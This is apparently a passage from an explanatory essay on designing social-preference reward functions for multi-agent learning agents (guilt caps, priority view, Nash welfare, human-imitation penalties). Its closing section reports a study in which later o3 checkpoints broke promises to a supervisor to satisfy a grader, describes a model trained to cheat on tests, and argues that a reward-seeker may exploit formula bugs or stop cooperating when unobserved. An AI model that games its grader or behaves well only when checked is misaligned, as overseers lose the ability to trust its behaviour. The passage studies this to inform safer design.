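The most direct remedy for guilt is to cap its effective weight. An agent gains from every apple only if β stays below 1 − γ²λ, which is about 0.044 in the example. But the cap also weakens cooperation, as in the Cleanup groups whose penalty had to be tuned low to keep the agents eating.

Caps on fines or gifts work in a similar way. If a fine could remove no more than the target's lead, the first fine in the earlier example would take 4 units from its target instead of 50. It would also deter less, because an agent caught only some of the time would still gain from overeating. A cap on warm glow ends the giving loop after a fixed number of gifts, but real gifts count towards the same cap. Rewarding only net giving, meaning what an agent gives to everyone minus what it gets from everyone, removes the loop completely, but it also removes the reward for passing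 on help to someone who needs it more.

Curved penalties can replace all-or-nothing choices with moderate ones, but the direction of the curve matters. With the squared guilt penalty described earlier, 0.05 times the square of the lead, each extra unit of lead adds about a tenth of the current lead to the penalty, so beyond a lead of 10 the agent would rather burn its own money than keep it. The lead never gets that large in the dictator game, but it easily could in a thousand-step game. A safer curve would start shallow, steepen as the gap grows and stop steepening before its slope reaches 1. Human data do not supply such a curve. Nunnari and Pozzi describe estimates by Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest that allowed for curvature but did not find guilt growing faster than the gap.

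Parfit's alternative, the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A reward function can apply this view by adding up the square root or logarithm of each agent's payoff. Lowering anyone's payoff lowers the total, so levelling down never increases the reward. With square roots, for example, payoffs of 5 and 10 score 5.4, while payoffs of 4 and 4 score 4. The agent still needs to know everyone's payoffs, and a selfish partner can still exploit its concern for the worse off.

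The geometric mean also has the advantage that its ranking of outcomes does not change if one agent triples all its reported rewards, because every outcome's score rises by the same factor. An agent can still attract help by hiding a fixed part of its income, because the formula gives most weight to whoever is closest to zero. Mohamed and colleagues used Nash welfare, a close relative of the geometric mean, to choose between training settings. In Cleanup, it favoured a group that produced 12% fewer apples than the altruists but left its poorest agent with 252 instead of none. In Harvest, it selected some groups that were equal mainly because they produced no more than selfish agents.

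Their record of who has been ahead across episodes deals with unequal roles more directly, but as noted earlier, it lost about a quarter of the best possible total in Escape Room. Sharing one accurate record among all the agents did not recover the loss. Switching the adjustment on from the start of training prevented cooperation from forming. In Cleanup, none of the 24 settings tested clearly improved on having no record.

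*Fairness over Equality* scales each agent's tally to its own range. This corrects for unequal roles, but an early windfall can hide later gains. An agent whose tally has ranged from 0 to 10 and now stands at 5 scores 0.5, while an agent whose tally stands at 2, its highest so far, scores 1. The richer agent therefore appears to be behind, and the poorer one receives the guilt penalty.

A more general remedy is to keep the agent close to human behaviour. The designer subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's choices depart from those of a model trained to imitate people. With the usual form of this penalty, the best policy is

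P(c) ∝ P_human(c) · exp(U(c) / τ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. An option that people never choose stays at zero however well it scores. But suppose people choose an option once in 10,000 times, and it beats all the others by 10τ. The agent then chooses it 69% of the time. A larger τ gives more protection and makes the formula matter less. The method also requires a record of what people do in the same environment, and it preserves their habits along with their restraint, including contributions that decay because people match each other only partly.

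### Learning what the grader wants

All these derivations assume that the agent will maximise the formula, but training guarantees only that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. An agent rewarded for low inequality in Cleanup might learn to pursue low inequality, or to walk to the river whenever apples are scarce. Both behaviours earn the same reward until the map changes. Højmark and colleagues recall an earlier agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

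A language model can also learn to work out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. A model that serves its developers should follow the leadership's preference in both cases.

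They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
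| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader far more closely. Across 14 coding tests, its choices of programming style also shifted further towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred, while its handling of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known authority, and in a test with short programs they used it to identify the right one each time. They also studied a model trained to cheat on its tests, and found that its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training.

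None of these models was trained on a social preference formula, and the results apply to the kinds of task tested. They still show that a model can behave well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. A model rewarded for low inequality could share fairly because it has learned to avoid inequality or because it predicts that a grader will check. More varied training may not separate the two, since a model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward in every new environment.

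The earlier derivations apply more fully to an agent that seeks reward than to one that has learned habits. An agent that has learned a habit, such as cleaning when apples are scarce, may never discover that it would score higher by burning its own payoff. A capable reward-seeker has a strong incentive to discover this, and to find any mistake in the program that computes the formula. If it concludes that nobody is computing the formula any more, its training gives it no reason to share.
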